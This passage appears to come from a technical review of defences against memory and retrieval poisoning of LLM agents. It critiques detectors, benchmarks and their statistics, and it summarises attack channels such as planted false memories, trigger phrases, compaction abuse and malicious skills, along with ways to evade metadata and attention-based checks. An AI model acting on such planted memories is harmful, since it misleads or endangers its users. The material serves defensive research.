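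The 0.082 bound also covers only the judge. The metadata check is designed to have a false alarm rate of about 5%, and a clean batch is flagged if either check flags it. The limit for the whole defence is therefore about 0.05 + 0.082 = 0.132. The measured rate of 0.096 is below this limit but above 0.082. But Deshmukh and Das describe the results as within the 0.082 bound in the conference abstract for *MemShield*.

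A developer who wanted a 5% bound for the whole defence could calibrate both checks conformally at 2.5% each. This would require at least 39 clean batches, because with fewer, the required rank exceeds the number of scores.

### Results in 48 test cells

Deshmukh and colleagues tested every combination of four judge models, three encoders and four datasets, which makes 48 cells. Each cell had 30 clean and 60 poisoned batches. The researchers' slides name two attacks, a simple coordinated one and one modelled on MINJA, while the abstract counts 12. These are the average detection rates for poisoned batches, with the false alarm rate of the full defence:

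| Judge model | Judge alone | Metadata alone | Both | False alarm rate, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.122 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.106 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.094 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.064 |
| Mean | 0.38 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.096 |

The judge failed completely on Mistral because the model gave probabilities near 1 for YES so often that calibration set the threshold at 1.0, which no probability can exceed, so the judge could never flag anything. Scoring each batch by its highest probability makes this failure more likely. With the threshold set at the second-highest of 30 scores, two clean batches that each contain one entry scored 1.0 are enough to disable the judge.

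The conformal bound still held for Mistral, because a judge that never flags anything raises no false alarms. Angelopoulos and Bates note that, in general, the guarantee holds even for a useless score. Deshmukh and colleagues see an advantage in that a developer can notice a threshold of 1.0 before any attack.

Llama 70B had a usable threshold but rarely rated an individual entry as malicious. This may be because the model was prompted to judge whether an entry is malicious, and a short false statement about a sandwich does not look like an attack. The small calibration set may also have contributed, because one or two unusual clean batches can raise the threshold. An AUROC for the judge would help separate these explanations.

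Deshmukh and colleagues conclude that increasing model size does not fix the problem, since the 70B model did worse than the 8B one. This is weak evidence because the two models come from one family and shared a prompt that nobody tuned for either. All four models also date from 2024, and the researchers leave calibration on models above 100 billion parameters to future work.

### What the judge adds

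Adding the judge to the metadata check left detection unchanged to two decimal places and added false alarms. On Mistral the judge never flagged anything, so the false alarm rate of 0.064 came entirely from the metadata check. If that check had about the same rate with the other models, the judge added roughly 3 percentage points to the false alarm rate on Qwen, 4 on Llama 8B and 6 on Llama 70B.

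Deshmukh and colleagues describe the full defence as "Pareto-better" in all 48 cells, meaning better in some respect and worse in none. Compared with the judge alone, that description can hold for detection and cost but not for false alarms, because the full defence flags every clean batch that the judge would flag, and sometimes others. Compared with the metadata alone, it has the same detection rate but costs more and raises more false alarms.

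The reported saving in judge calls depends on the mix of test batches. The full defence used 67.8% fewer judge calls than a system that sends every batch to the judge, but two-thirds of the test batches were poisoned, and the metadata check caught nearly all of those before they reached the judge. In ordinary use, almost every batch would be clean. At Mistral's false alarm rate, about 94% of clean batches would go on to the judge, each requiring four calls when k is 4, and the saving would shrink to about 6%.

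The judge would be more useful against attacks that leave no pattern in the metadata, such as a single planted entry like the false address notice. Deshmukh and colleagues place this case outside MemShield's scope, and the judge would be the only check likely to stop it. The judge's detection rates in the table probably overstate how often it would catch a single entry, because they come from batches with several poisoned entries, any one of which could trigger a flag.

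Each cell is too small to show much about its combination. With 30 clean batches per cell, one false alarm changes the rate by 3.3 percentage points. The false-alarm rate exceeded the researchers' target of 10% in 23 of the 48 cells. If the true rate were 9.6% everywhere, about 16 cells would exceed the target by chance, so some of the variation probably reflects real differences between cells.

### How the simulated metadata shaped the result

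The detection rate of 0.99 depends on the test entries' writers, times and context tags. Three of the datasets (StrategyQA, NQ-Open and HotpotQA) contain general-knowledge questions, and the fourth, CodeSearchNet, contains program code. None of them is a log of an agent's memory, so the researchers had to supply at least the session tags and the attacker's records.

They also defined the attack by the same three properties that MemShield measures, so a planted batch with one writer, one session and two-second gaps is almost guaranteed a high score. The result shows that the formula detects this pattern, but not how often real attackers leave it. An attacker could instead use several accounts or spread the entries over several days.

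Deshmukh and colleagues also report that detection rises with the number of poisoned entries, from 0.73 with two to 0.93 with three and 1.00 with four or more. If these rates apply to the main test, an average of 0.99 means that most of its attacks used at least four. Four entries can fill the whole batch when k is 4. The sandwich example, with three planted entries and one genuine one, is therefore harder to detect than most attacks in the test.

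Writer names may have made the planted entries easier for the judge to spot. The judge's prompt includes the writer's name, and in the sandwich example the attacker's account is called "poison_w0". If the experiments used such labels unchanged, the judge saw the word "poison" next to the planted entries and still missed most of them on Llama 70B.

*Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (2026) also uses a conformal threshold, and looks for coordinated passages by their content. Its detector flagged about 50% of attacked queries and 10% of benign ones. *MemShield*'s results look much stronger, but the tests differ too much for a direct comparison, and the attackers in *MemShield* left much clearer evidence than real ones might.

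The metadata of clean entries matters just as much. If a user plans a trip with an agent, the agent might save four notes within ten minutes and retrieve all four when the user later asks about the trip. If the notes have the same writer and session tag, then T = 1, W = 0.75 and C = 1. Each value is higher than in the sandwich attack, and all the weights are positive, so the batch must score above the attack's 0.91. With the threshold at 0.78, MemShield would flag the user's travel notes. A threshold high enough to prevent this false alarm would also let the sandwich attack pass.

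Detection in the tests was stable for Δ from 15 minutes to six hours. This suggests that the clean entries in a batch were rarely written on the same morning or afternoon. In a real store, a six-hour window would count most notes from half a day's work as a burst.

Writer overlap also depends on what the system records as the writer. If a personal assistant saves every note under its own name, W is 0.75 for every batch of four and provides no information. Recording the user instead makes no difference when there is only one user. The feature is more useful in a store many people share, if the system records whose request led to each entry. The requests behind a MINJA attack, for instance, could all come from one account.

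Even an accurate writer field does not show whether the writer is honest. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) describes a hijacked plugin that still has permission to write to memory, so its false entries carry a valid signature. MemShield would detect a sudden cluster of entries from the plugin on one subject. But if the plugin had always saved its entries in clusters, the false entries would have the same metadata pattern as the genuine ones.

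## Signals inside the model that reads the entry

A false entry can have ordinary wording and an ordinary record of its origin, but to succeed it must change what the model writes. Several detectors therefore take measurements while the model processes the retrieved text. They use four kinds:

- Attention weights: at each step of writing, the model gives every earlier token a weight that controls how much information it takes from that token.
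- Activations: the model's internal values, which form one vector per token at each layer.
- Token probabilities: the model gives every possible next token a probability, and high values for the chosen tokens mean that it is confident.
- Output embedding: the embedding of the finished answer, which a separate encoder computes.

### Attention that collapses onto poisoned documents

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, published in August, present a detector called D-SCAN that relies on attention. For each retrieved document D_k, it adds up the attention that the document's tokens receive from all the tokens of the answer, then divides by the document's length L_k:

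Attn(D_k) = (1 / L_k) Σ_t Σ_(j in D_k) α_(t,j)

Here α_(t,j) is the weight that answer token t gives to document token j. Dividing each result by the total for the batch gives the document's share of attention, w_k. The spread of these shares is their entropy:

H = −Σ w_k ln w_k

If five documents each receive a 0.2 share of the attention, the entropy H is 1.61, the maximum for five documents. If one document receives 0.8 and the other four receive 0.05 each, H falls to 0.78. Ren and colleagues call such a drop attention collapse. With Llama-3.1-8B, they found that attention was spread fairly evenly in clean batches and concentrated on the planted documents in poisoned ones.

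Poisoned answers also had higher average token probabilities, and ten sampled answers to the same question differed less from one another. A detector that flags answers with low model confidence would therefore miss these attacks.

D-SCAN computes the entropy, variance and density of attention for single tokens and for whole documents. A linear classifier, trained on labelled clean and poisoned batches, combines these features into a score.

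The tests used three sets of questions that require facts from more than one document. A clean batch had five Wikipedia passages, and a poisoned batch had PoisonedRAG texts in place of two of them. There were equal numbers of each, though the paper does not give the totals. These are the AUROC values:

| Detector | 2Wiki | HotpotQA | Musique |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-SCAN, ten sampled answers | 0.934 | 0.833 | 0.906 |
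| D-SCAN, one answer | 0.874 | 0.801 | 0.881 |
| Qwen2.5-7B as an LLM judge | 0.854 | 0.788 | 0.850 |
| RevPRAG | 0.753 | 0.713 | 0.741 |

With a single answer, D-SCAN was only slightly better than a small model that judged the text, but the judge had the higher F1 on all three datasets. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct. Ren and colleagues report it instead of a false alarm rate. With ten answers, D-SCAN's F1 on HotpotQA was 0.778, so if it caught 80% of the poisoned batches, it also flagged about 26% of the clean ones.

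Ren and colleagues conclude that concentration on particular documents is the dominant signal, because removing the document-level features hurt performance more than removing the token-level ones. This was the case on 2Wiki and, by a small margin, on Musique, but on HotpotQA removing the token-level features hurt more.

D-SCAN also detected poisoned batches when the model kept its answer despite the attack, though less well than when the attack succeeded. This helps security because a document that fails on one question might succeed on another. It also means that high attention is weak evidence that a document changed the answer.

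The method may be less effective when an attacker plants more documents. If two poisoned documents have shares of 0.4 each and three clean ones split the rest equally, H is 1.27. If all five documents are poisoned and receive equal attention, H returns to 1.61, the same as for a clean batch with equal attention. This can happen in practice, since PoisonedRAG texts took nearly all the places in the CleanBase tests. Ren and colleagues tested only batches with two poisoned documents.

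### RevPRAG's classifier on activations

The earlier detector *RevPRAG* takes the activations of the last input token from every layer. At that point the model has read the documents and the question but has not begun to answer. RevPRAG normalises these values and passes them to ResNet18, a neural network designed for images, which turns them into a new vector.

Training uses groups of three examples: an anchor a, an example p with the same label, and an example n with the other label. The network minimises

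L = max[dist(a, p) − dist(a, n) + margin, 0]

which moves examples with the same label closer together. A new case then gets the label of its nearest neighbour in a support set of labelled examples, 100 by default.

The researchers built 3,000 examples from each of three question datasets, half of them poisoned. They used 70% for training, 20% for testing and 10% for the support set. Across five models, from GPT2-XL to Llama2-13B, detection rates were between 97.0% and 99.9% and false alarm rates between 0.1% and 7.0%. All five retrieved texts could be poisoned in the default setup, but the results were similar when only one was. With one poisoned text, detection rates on HotpotQA were between 97.0% and 98.9% and false alarm rates between 2.2% and 4.9%.

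These figures leave out the difficult cases. The "correct" examples had accurate text and a right answer, and the "poisoned" ones had planted text and the attacker's answer. Neither group included failed attacks or clean batches that the model answered wrongly. Ren and colleagues' test did include failed attacks, which may explain part of RevPRAG's much lower scores there.

Much of the difference between poisoned and clean cases may also have been visible in the text itself. On HotpotQA with Llama3-8B, a classifier that read only the retrieved text detected 95.6% of poisoned cases with 1.8% false alarms, against 97.3% and 1.7% for RevPRAG. RevPRAG had a clearer advantage on the other two datasets, where its false alarm rate was about 1%, against 6% to 7% for the text classifier. The researchers also added spelling and grammar mistakes to half of the clean texts, which made little difference.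 A stricter control would have a language model rewrite the clean texts, since a language model had written most of the poisoned ones.

Activations can also be useful before an entry is saved. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) studied documents with hidden instructions that make an assistant save a false memory about its user. Simple classifiers on the activations separated these documents from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.99 across six models. As few as 125 training documents were enough for an AUROC above 0.95. However, the saved memory may be a plain sentence about the user's favourite brand, without the instruction that produced it, so the same classifier might not recognise it as poisoned at retrieval.

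Both classifiers need examples of poison for training, and their performance on attacks and models absent from that training needs separate testing.

### Outliers among summaries

A preliminary study from March uses only clean examples. Levi (2026), in *Towards Unsupervised Adversarial Document Detection in Retrieval Augmented Generation Systems*, also assumes that the defender does not know which question the attacker is targeting. Instead of answering a question, the model summarises the retrieved documents. The detector takes three measurements from each summary:

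- the activations of the model's last layer
- TokenSAR, an entropy-based measure of uncertainty computed from token probabilities
- the embedding of the summary

The detector makes ten summaries from different combinations of clean documents. For TokenSAR, it records the mean and standard deviation of the ten values. For activations and embeddings, it finds the centre of the ten vectors and records their distances from it. It then applies Grubbs' test for outliers to the summary of a suspect batch. In the test's usual form and at Levi's settings, a value is an outlier if it lies more than about 2.2 standard deviations from the mean.

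Levi tested 100 HotpotQA questions with Llama-3.1 8B, replacing one, two or three of five clean documents with PoisonedRAG texts. At least one of three measurements (TokenSAR, embeddings and activations) flagged 2,010 of the 2,496 poisoned batches, or 80.5%. TokenSAR flagged all 2,010, so the embeddings (1,972) and activations (1,950) added no detections in this test, although Levi describes the three as partly complementary.

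The total was also 2,010 when the model answered the target question instead of writing a summary, and Levi concludes that the defender does not need to know the question. The totals for TokenSAR and activations were identical under both prompts. This is surprising because the two prompts produce different texts, so the comparison needs repeating.

A larger problem is that the detector's false alarm rate is unknown. Levi leaves a proper measurement to future work, and there is reason to expect many false alarms because the centre is an average of the ten reference vectors, so it tends to lie closer to them than to new vectors. If all the vectors are independent and come from the same source, the typical distance of a new one is √(11/9), or about 1.11, times that of a reference. When the reference distances have a standard deviation below 5% of their mean, an ordinary clean batch would count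 as an outlier. With 100 references, a new vector would typically be only about 1% farther from the centre than a reference.

Levi suggests that TokenSAR works because contradictions between documents make the model less certain, while Ren and colleagues found that poison makes it more confident. Both could be right, since a model writing a summary has to deal with contradictions that it can ignore when giving a short answer. Grubbs' test flags unusually low values as well as high ones, so Levi's totals do not show whether uncertainty rose or fell.

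### Finding the entry responsible

If RevPRAG flags an answer based on five documents, any of the five could be the cause. Levi's test has the same limitation. D-SCAN computes each document's share of attention. Ren and colleagues say it can locate the poisoned one, but they do not report how often it identifies the right document.

*Through the Stealth Lens* (Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues, 2025) measured this for a similar method, the AV Filter. The filter computes each passage's percentage share of attention and takes the variance of the shares. If the variance is above 26.2, it removes the passage with the largest share and repeats the calculation, up to a fixed number of removals. Suppose one of ten passages receives 28% of the attention and the others receive 8% each. The variance is 36, so the filter removes the first passage. If that passage received 20% and the others shared the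 rest equally, the variance would be about 11 and the filter would keep it.

In the main tests, one of ten passages was poisoned. Among attacks that had succeeded without a defence, the filter removed the poisoned passage 86% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 47% to 100%, depending on the model and dataset.

Another approach starts from an answer already known to be wrong. In *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), a user reports the answer with a feedback button, and the system searches the store for the texts that caused it. Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) do this search with attention weights in *AttnTrace*. They found that when several texts support the same answer, attention is split among them, which can hide their influence. AttnTrace therefore repeats the measurement on random subsets of the documents and averages the results. On HotpotQA,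 it traced malicious instructions with precision and recall of 0.95.

AttnTrace's score shows which text contributed most to an answer. Accurate answers also have a text that contributed most, so the score is evidence of poisoning only when the answer is already known to be bad.

### When one clean document has the answer

If a user asks for Anna's address and only one of five retrieved notes contains it, the model's attention should concentrate on that note, whether the address is true or false. D-SCAN could misclassify this as attention collapse. Dividing attention by length may make this error more likely for short notes, because a 50-token note that receives as much total attention as a 200-token document has four times the attention per token.

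Ren and colleagues do not report a control in which a single clean document determines the answer. Their questions also made the problem less likely to appear, because an honest answer had to draw on several documents.

The closest evidence comes from Choudhary and colleagues, who counted how often the AV Filter removed anything from a clean batch. It did so 24% of the time on average, 36% on Natural Questions, and about 10% on a set of multiple-choice questions. Part of this rate comes from the threshold, which they set one standard deviation above the clean mean. If the variances were normally distributed, that threshold alone would flag 16% of clean batches. They did not separate batches with one useful passage from batches with several, so the effect of a decisive document remains unmeasured.

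When there was no attack, the filter lowered accuracy by only 4 to 6 percentage points on average. Choudhary and colleagues explain that losing one passage rarely matters when others support the same answer, and their method assumes at least two supporting passages. They acknowledge that the filter may remove correct passages when there are few of them. In a personal memory store, a single note is often the only source for a fact.

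An entry can also receive high attention without causing harm. One model that Pulipaka and colleagues tested, GPT-OSS-20B, gave noticeable attention to the malicious instructions but never saved the false memory. Removing an entry and generating the answer again, as MemPoison did, would measure the entry's influence more directly. But removing the only correct note would also change the answer, so even a perfect measure of influence could not show that an entry is false.

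### Access and computing

| Method | Access to the model | Computing |
|---|---|---|
| D-SCAN | Attention weights | One answer, or ten for the best results, and a linear classifier |
| RevPRAG | Activations from all layers | About 0.002 seconds per case, after training |
| Levi's test | Output text for embeddings, token probabilities for TokenSAR, or activations | Ten reference summaries and one for each suspect batch |
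| AV Filter | Attention weights | A new attention calculation after each removal |
| AttnTrace | Attention weights | About 10 seconds per answer |

A developer who cannot see a rented model's attention weights can use an open model's weights instead. Choudhary and colleagues protected GPT-4o using attention weights from Mistral-7B, and the success rate of PoisonedRAG texts on one dataset fell from 26.6% to 9.2%. Wang and colleagues propose the same substitution for tracing. Because the weights come from the substitute, the method depends on both models attending to the same passages.

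## Benchmarks and error measures

The MINJA attack was far less successful in Gowda's tests than in those of Dong and colleagues, who designed it. Both sets of results can be right, because an attack's success depends on what else is in the store, what users ask, how many entries the system retrieves and which stage the researchers count as success. A detector's error rates depend on most of the same factors.

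### What a test has to fix

A result is hard to interpret unless the researchers state:

- how many clean entries the store holds, and on what subjects
- how many poisoned entries the attacker plants, in total and per target
- which queries follow, whether they contain a trigger, and how many entries the system retrieves for each
- which stage counts as success, and what the rate is a share of
- which ordinary tasks the agent must still complete

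The last item calls for four runs, covering clean and poisoned data with and without the defence. If researchers leave out the clean run with the defence, a detector that rejects everything looks perfect.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 155 sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, which an agent carries out with one of five memory systems. It measures clean work by the share of tasks the agent completes and, in some sequences, by whether the agent can still answer a question about an old conversation. Poisoning left task completion largely intact but made answers about old conversations worse with three of the five systems, damage that measuring task completion alone would have missed. The benchmark does not yet test any defences.

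### MPBench

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, presented a benchmark called MPBench in June. It starts from four channels through which outside content gets into an agent's memory:

1. A text tells the agent to save something, and the agent obeys.
2. The agent's system prompt tells it to save relevant information, and the agent decides what qualifies.
3. The agent condenses a long conversation to free up space, which engineers call compaction, and saves the summary.
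4. The agent turns a finished task into a reusable procedure, called a skill.

Dash and colleagues trace attacks on these channels to nine vulnerabilities. Two are limits of the model, which cannot reliably separate instructions from data or track where a statement came from. Two are in the prompts, which give vague rules on what to save and compaction instructions that ignore sources. The other five are in the software, which saves without checking, mixes all sources in one context, lets an attacker trigger compaction with a long text, adds new skills without checking them, and revises skills automatically, so a revision can build on a malicious step.

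The benchmark has 3,240 attack cases in six classes. After each task, an LLM judge looks for the attacker's instruction in the agent's memory. The agent then receives a related request in a new session, and the researchers check whether its response follows the instruction.

Dash and colleagues call the first rate attack success and the second retrieval success. These names are easy to misread. The first measures injection only. The second requires changed behaviour, and it is a share of the cases in which injection succeeded. Multiplying the two gives the end-to-end rate, which the table adds for OpenClaw and HERMES, the two openly available agents in the test:

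| Attack | OpenClaw: saved | Then acted on | End to end | HERMES: saved | Then acted on | End to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command to remember | 18.3% | 44.2% | 8.1% | 42.7% | 86.3% | 36.8% |
| Command that takes effect when the user says "yes" | 67.9% | 13.8% | 9.4% | 76.0% | 92.8% | 70.5% |
| Claim repeated until compaction keeps it | 45.1% | 11.3% | 5.1% | 85.2% | 69.9% | 59.5% |
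| Plausible false fact | 8.3% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 42.1% | 27.2% |
| False record of a past task | 31.7% | 11.7% | 3.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% | 26.0% |
| Malicious step in a new skill | – | – | – | 58.3% | 61.7% | 36.0% |
| Average | 34.3% | 17.4% | 5.3% | 66.7% | 64.7% | 42.7% |

The paper's main figures, 50.46% for saving and 41.05% for acting on what was saved, are averages over both agents. They describe neither agent well because the end-to-end rate is eight times as high on HERMES as on OpenClaw.

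Dash and colleagues attribute the difference to the agents' design. HERMES saves more readily, and it copies its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session. OpenClaw consults its memory only when the agent calls a search tool. This design also affects monitoring, because a detector that reads tool logs could see OpenClaw search its memory, but HERMES has no such step to log. According to *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026), attacks through retrieval that produces no logged tool call succeeded 50% to 82% of the time and left no signature in the log.

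MPBench also has 2,997 benign cases, which Dash and colleagues used to measure the false alarms of four existing filters. In some of these cases, the agent should save something. Without such cases, a filter that blocked every write would make no mistakes on the benign set.

The results are imperfect estimates of risk. Both agents ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B. For email, Slack and web pages, the test placed the attack in a labelled block and told the agent not to trust it, which may have made the agent more careful than in ordinary use. A language model wrote the cases from templates, so the 600 cases in a typical class are variations on a few ideas. Dash and colleagues do not report how many clean entries were in the store, a number that matters most for an agent that searches its memory, as OpenClaw does.

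### Competition from clean entries

With top-k retrieval, a poisoned entry reaches the model only if fewer than k other entries are closer to the query. If two clean entries in a store of 200 are closer, the poisoned entry ranks third. In a store of 1,000 entries with the same mix of subjects, about ten would be closer, and it would rank about eleventh. If k is 5, the attack fails in the larger store because the poisoned entry isn't retrieved.

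In Gowda's measurements, enlarging the store from 200 to 1,000 entries reduced retrieval success by a factor of 4.6 for MINJA and 7.1 for InjecMEM.

The total size of the store matters less than the number of clean entries on the same subject. PoisonedRAG succeeded in a store of 2.7 million texts. In another of Gowda's tests, the store again had 1,000 entries, but the system retrieved MINJA entries for 58% of queries instead of 14%. Only 82 of the store's entries were factual passages of the kind the test questions asked about, and the rest were filler. Gowda attributes the increase to the store's more uniform subject matter, but the small number of competing entries explains it at least as well.

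Sunil and colleagues varied both the store and the number of entries retrieved in their health-record study. The attack tries to make the agent look up the wrong patient. With an empty store, it succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini. With six correct records already in the store, two of them about the targeted patient, it succeeded about 7% of the time. Sunil and colleagues then increased the number of attack messages from two to four, which made little difference, and raised the number of entries retrieved:

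| Entries retrieved | Poison reached GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini used the wrong patient | Llama 3.1 8B used the wrong patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26% | 6% | 0% |
| 5 | 50% | 20% | 13% |
| 10 | 100% | 38% | 27% |

The store probably held only ten entries by then, six correct records and four from the attack. Retrieving ten would return all of them, so the last row applies to an agent that reads its whole memory each time and is weak evidence about searching a large store.

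Sunil and colleagues argue that the millions of records in a real hospital system would make the attack very hard. Their argument holds only if enough of those records resemble questions about the same patient, and a newly admitted patient has few records.

The study's label for the second column is "injection success rate". But on GPT-4o-mini the rate rises with the number of entries retrieved. Retrieval happens after the write and cannot affect whether it succeeded, so the rate must measure whether the poison reached the model. The evidence covers only one pair of patients, one target question and 50 wordings of the attack. Some results, such as 27.27%, cannot be a share of 50 runs, so the number of runs behind each figure is uncertain.

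In MemoryDojo, the ranking of the memory systems changed when poisoned entries had to compete with harmless ones. Yang and colleagues loaded about 50 harmless past conversations into memory before the tasks began. Letta had been the most affected system without these conversations, retrieving poison in 56% of later tasks. That fell to 8% once they were added, and the attack no longer changed the agent's behaviour in any later task.

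### Queries with and without the trigger

AgentPoison relies on a trigger phrase in the user's request, but Gowda notes that earlier reproductions tested it with ordinary queries. The system retrieved a poisoned entry for 25% of queries without the trigger and 100% of queries with it.

The corrected figure is the right measure of the attack as designed. The lower figure is also useful because it measures how often the poisoned entry appears for people who never use the trigger, and those appearances could lead someone to notice it. Neither figure includes the chance that a request contains the trigger. If one request in ten did, the overall rate would be 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 25% = 32.5%.

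How the system saves text also affects the result. When Gowda repeated the test on Mem0, which uses a language model to rewrite each entry before saving it, AgentPoison's retrieval success fell from 100% to zero because the rewriting removed the optimized wording. Rewriting offers less protection against an instruction in plain language. In MemoryDojo, at least part of the attacker's message survived Mem0's processing in 61% of runs, even though the text was not tuned.

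### When poisoned entries are rare

The share of alarms that are real, called the precision, depends on how rare poisoned entries are. If π is the share of entries that are poisoned, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then

precision = πd / [πd + (1 − π)f]

Suppose a store has 1,000 entries, 5 of them poisoned, and a detector has a 90% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate. On average, the detector flags 4.5 poisoned entries and 0.05 × 995 = 49.75 clean ones, so its precision is 4.5/54.25, or about 8%.

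On a test set with MPBench's mix of 3,240 attacks and 2,997 benign cases, the same detector would have a precision of 95% and an F1 of 0.92, compared with an F1 of 0.15 in the store. AUROC would be the same in both if the attacks and the clean material were of the same kind. Precision and F1 from a balanced test therefore give little indication of how many alarms would be real in a working store.

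At least half the alarms in this store would be real only if the false alarm rate were 0.45% or lower. Researchers need well over a thousand clean entries to measure a rate that low with any accuracy, and many tests of risk scores use far fewer.

### Small samples

If a detector catches all five poisoned entries in a test, its observed detection rate is 100%. But a detector with a true rate of 48% would also catch five out of five about 2.5% of the time (0.48⁵ ≈ 0.025), so 48% is the lower end of the usual 95% confidence interval. If each rate in Gowda's main test is a count out of the 5, 10 or 15 poisoned entries planted, the intervals are wide:

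| Detector and attack | Caught | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Composite, AgentPoison | 5 of 5 | 48% to 100% |
| Composite, MINJA | 10 of 10 | 69% to 100% |
| Composite, InjecMEM | 15 of 15 | 78% to 100% |
| MEMSAD, MINJA | 4 of 10 | 12% to 74% |
| MEMSAD, InjecMEM | 3 of 15 | 4% to 48% |

A detector would have to catch 72 entries without a miss to raise the lower limit to 95%. Even these intervals are too narrow if the entries resemble each other, because the calculation treats them as independent. Gowda's 15 InjecMEM entries came from eight templates.

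Gowda also tested whether MEMSAD's detection rates were significantly above 5%, using a cutoff of p = 0.003 to allow for 15 comparisons. For InjecMEM, catching 3 of 15 gives p = 0.036, which is above the cutoff, but Gowda reports 0.001, which is below it. For MINJA, catching 4 of 10 gives p = 0.001, but Gowda reports a value below one in a million. The published values must therefore come from a larger sample or a different calculation.

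Small samples of clean entries leave the false alarm rate uncertain. The GPT-4o-mini judge in Gowda's comparison flagged none of the 50 clean entries, which is compatible with an actual false alarm rate of up to 7%. At that rate, a store of 1,000 clean entries would produce about 70 false alarms.

### Effects that appear later

A poisoned memory may do nothing until a suitable request arrives. Pulipaka and colleagues call this sleeper memory poisoning and measured its stages separately in May. One of their false memories might be that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain address. To test its effect, the researchers started a new session without the document that had planted it. Half of the new sessions concerned subjects related to the false memory and half did not. These are the ranges across six models, with another language model choosing which memories to retrieve:

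| | Related sessions | Unrelated sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation: memory retrieved | 90–95% | 3–8% |
| Conversation: memory used, if retrieved | 42–85% | 0–6% |
| Conversation: end to end | 41–74% | 0–1% |
| Agent task: memory retrieved | 94–98% | 13–18% |
| Agent task: memory used, if retrieved | 60–89% | 6–17% |
| Agent task: end to end | 3–66% | 0–5% |

A test that followed the injection with an unrelated request would conclude that the attack had almost no effect.

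The paper's most prominent figure, 60% to 89%, is the rate at which agents acted on a false memory already in their context. It excludes attacks that fail earlier, when the entry must be saved and retrieved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted on the memory in 60% of related agent tasks, but when it managed its own memory, it saved the false entry in only 6.5% of attempts at this kind of attack. With a 94% retrieval rate, about 4% of attempts would succeed overall.

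Pulipaka and colleagues also tried attacks by hand on the public web versions of three assistants, and the Claude model saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases. They chose attacks that had already worked, so the result confirms that these attacks carry over to a real product but can't be used to estimate how often a new one would succeed.

These tests did not require months of other activity before the new session. MemoryDojo follows agents for up to 60 sessions. For four of the five memory systems, the poisoning affected a smaller share of tasks once more than 30 sessions had passed than it did in the first ten. For Letta, the share stayed at around 15%. Yang and colleagues link this to the core memory that Letta supplies to the model in every session.

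Whether a check can find an attack also depends on when the attack's effects appear. In Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, a researcher describes studying 2,614 simulated attack trajectories with Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary. They studied four kinds of attack: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, triggered backdoors and slow drift. Evaluations that looked at one step at a time could miss backdoors and slow drift until their effects appeared in later interactions.

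A detector that only compares each step with the previous one can miss gradual drift. Suppose it measures an agent's behaviour on a scale from 0 to 1 and raises an alarm if the behaviour changes by more than 0.10 in one step. An attack that shifts the behaviour by 0.02 per step never raises the alarm, though after 25 steps the total change is 0.50. Comparing each step with the starting point, with the same threshold, would raise the alarm at the sixth step, but it would also flag a user whose preferences had gradually changed. *DriftGuard* (2026) proposes measuring how much each retrieved memory contributes to the drift.

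An agent with a backdoor may behave normally until the trigger arrives, so a test has to continue past that point. It should also report whether the alarm came before the first harmful action, because an alarm raised one step too late still counts as a detection if researchers score whole trajectories.

### Repeated exposure

Even an attack with a low success rate per query has many chances to work if the poisoned entry stays in the store. If each query retrieves it with probability r, independently of the others, the chance of at least one retrieval in n queries is

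P = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

Gowda uses this formula to claim that MINJA, with r = 0.14, reaches "90% compromise" in four sessions. The claim holds because Gowda's appendix assumes five queries per session, so four sessions contain 20 queries, which gives 95%. Reaching 90% takes 16 queries, and four queries would give only 45%.

"Compromise" here means only that the entry is retrieved. GPT-4o-mini did not act on any MINJA entry in Gowda's tests, so the same 20 queries would probably have caused no harm with that model. The calculation also assumes that every query concerns the attacker's subject. If only one in ten did, and the others never retrieved the entry, r would be 0.014 and reaching 90% would take 164 queries, or 33 sessions.

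Independence is also doubtful, because a given question always retrieves the same entries as long as the store stays the same. A user who keeps asking a question that does not retrieve the poison will never be exposed to it, however many sessions pass.

MemoryDojo allows a rough check of this assumption, because Yang and colleagues report both the share of later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted and the share of runs in which this happened at least once. In the tests with past conversations in memory, each run had about 21 later tasks on average. The last column applies the formula to that number:

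| Memory system | Later tasks affected | Runs affected | Runs expected if tasks were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memora | 5.3% | 45% | 68% |
| A-MEM | 4.7% | 31% | 63% |
| Mem0 | 2.6% | 22% | 42% |
| Graphiti | 1.5% | 13% | 28% |

The formula overestimates the number of affected runs in every case. Part of the gap arises because the runs differed in length, which lowers the expected figures. Successful attacks probably also clustered in the same runs.

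Because of this clustering, counting runs instead of tasks can reverse a comparison. In MemoryDojo's shorter tests, where each run stayed within one kind of work, the untuned attack affected 15.3% of later tasks with Letta and 7.8% with Graphiti, but it affected 16.7% of runs with Letta and 24.7% with Graphiti.

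## Transfer to new attacks, models and data

More test entries would narrow the confidence intervals around a detection rate, but the rate would still describe only the kind of attack, model and text in the test. Three changes can separate a test from ordinary use:

- The attack may be one that the developer did not use to build or tune the detector.
- The agent may run on a different language model, or its store may use a different encoder.
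- The store may hold a different body of text, such as office notes instead of encyclopedia passages.

New attacks, models and data each need their own test, because a detector can handle one of these changes and fail on another. All three changes can occur even if the attacker doesn't know the detector exists.

### Leaving one attack out of training

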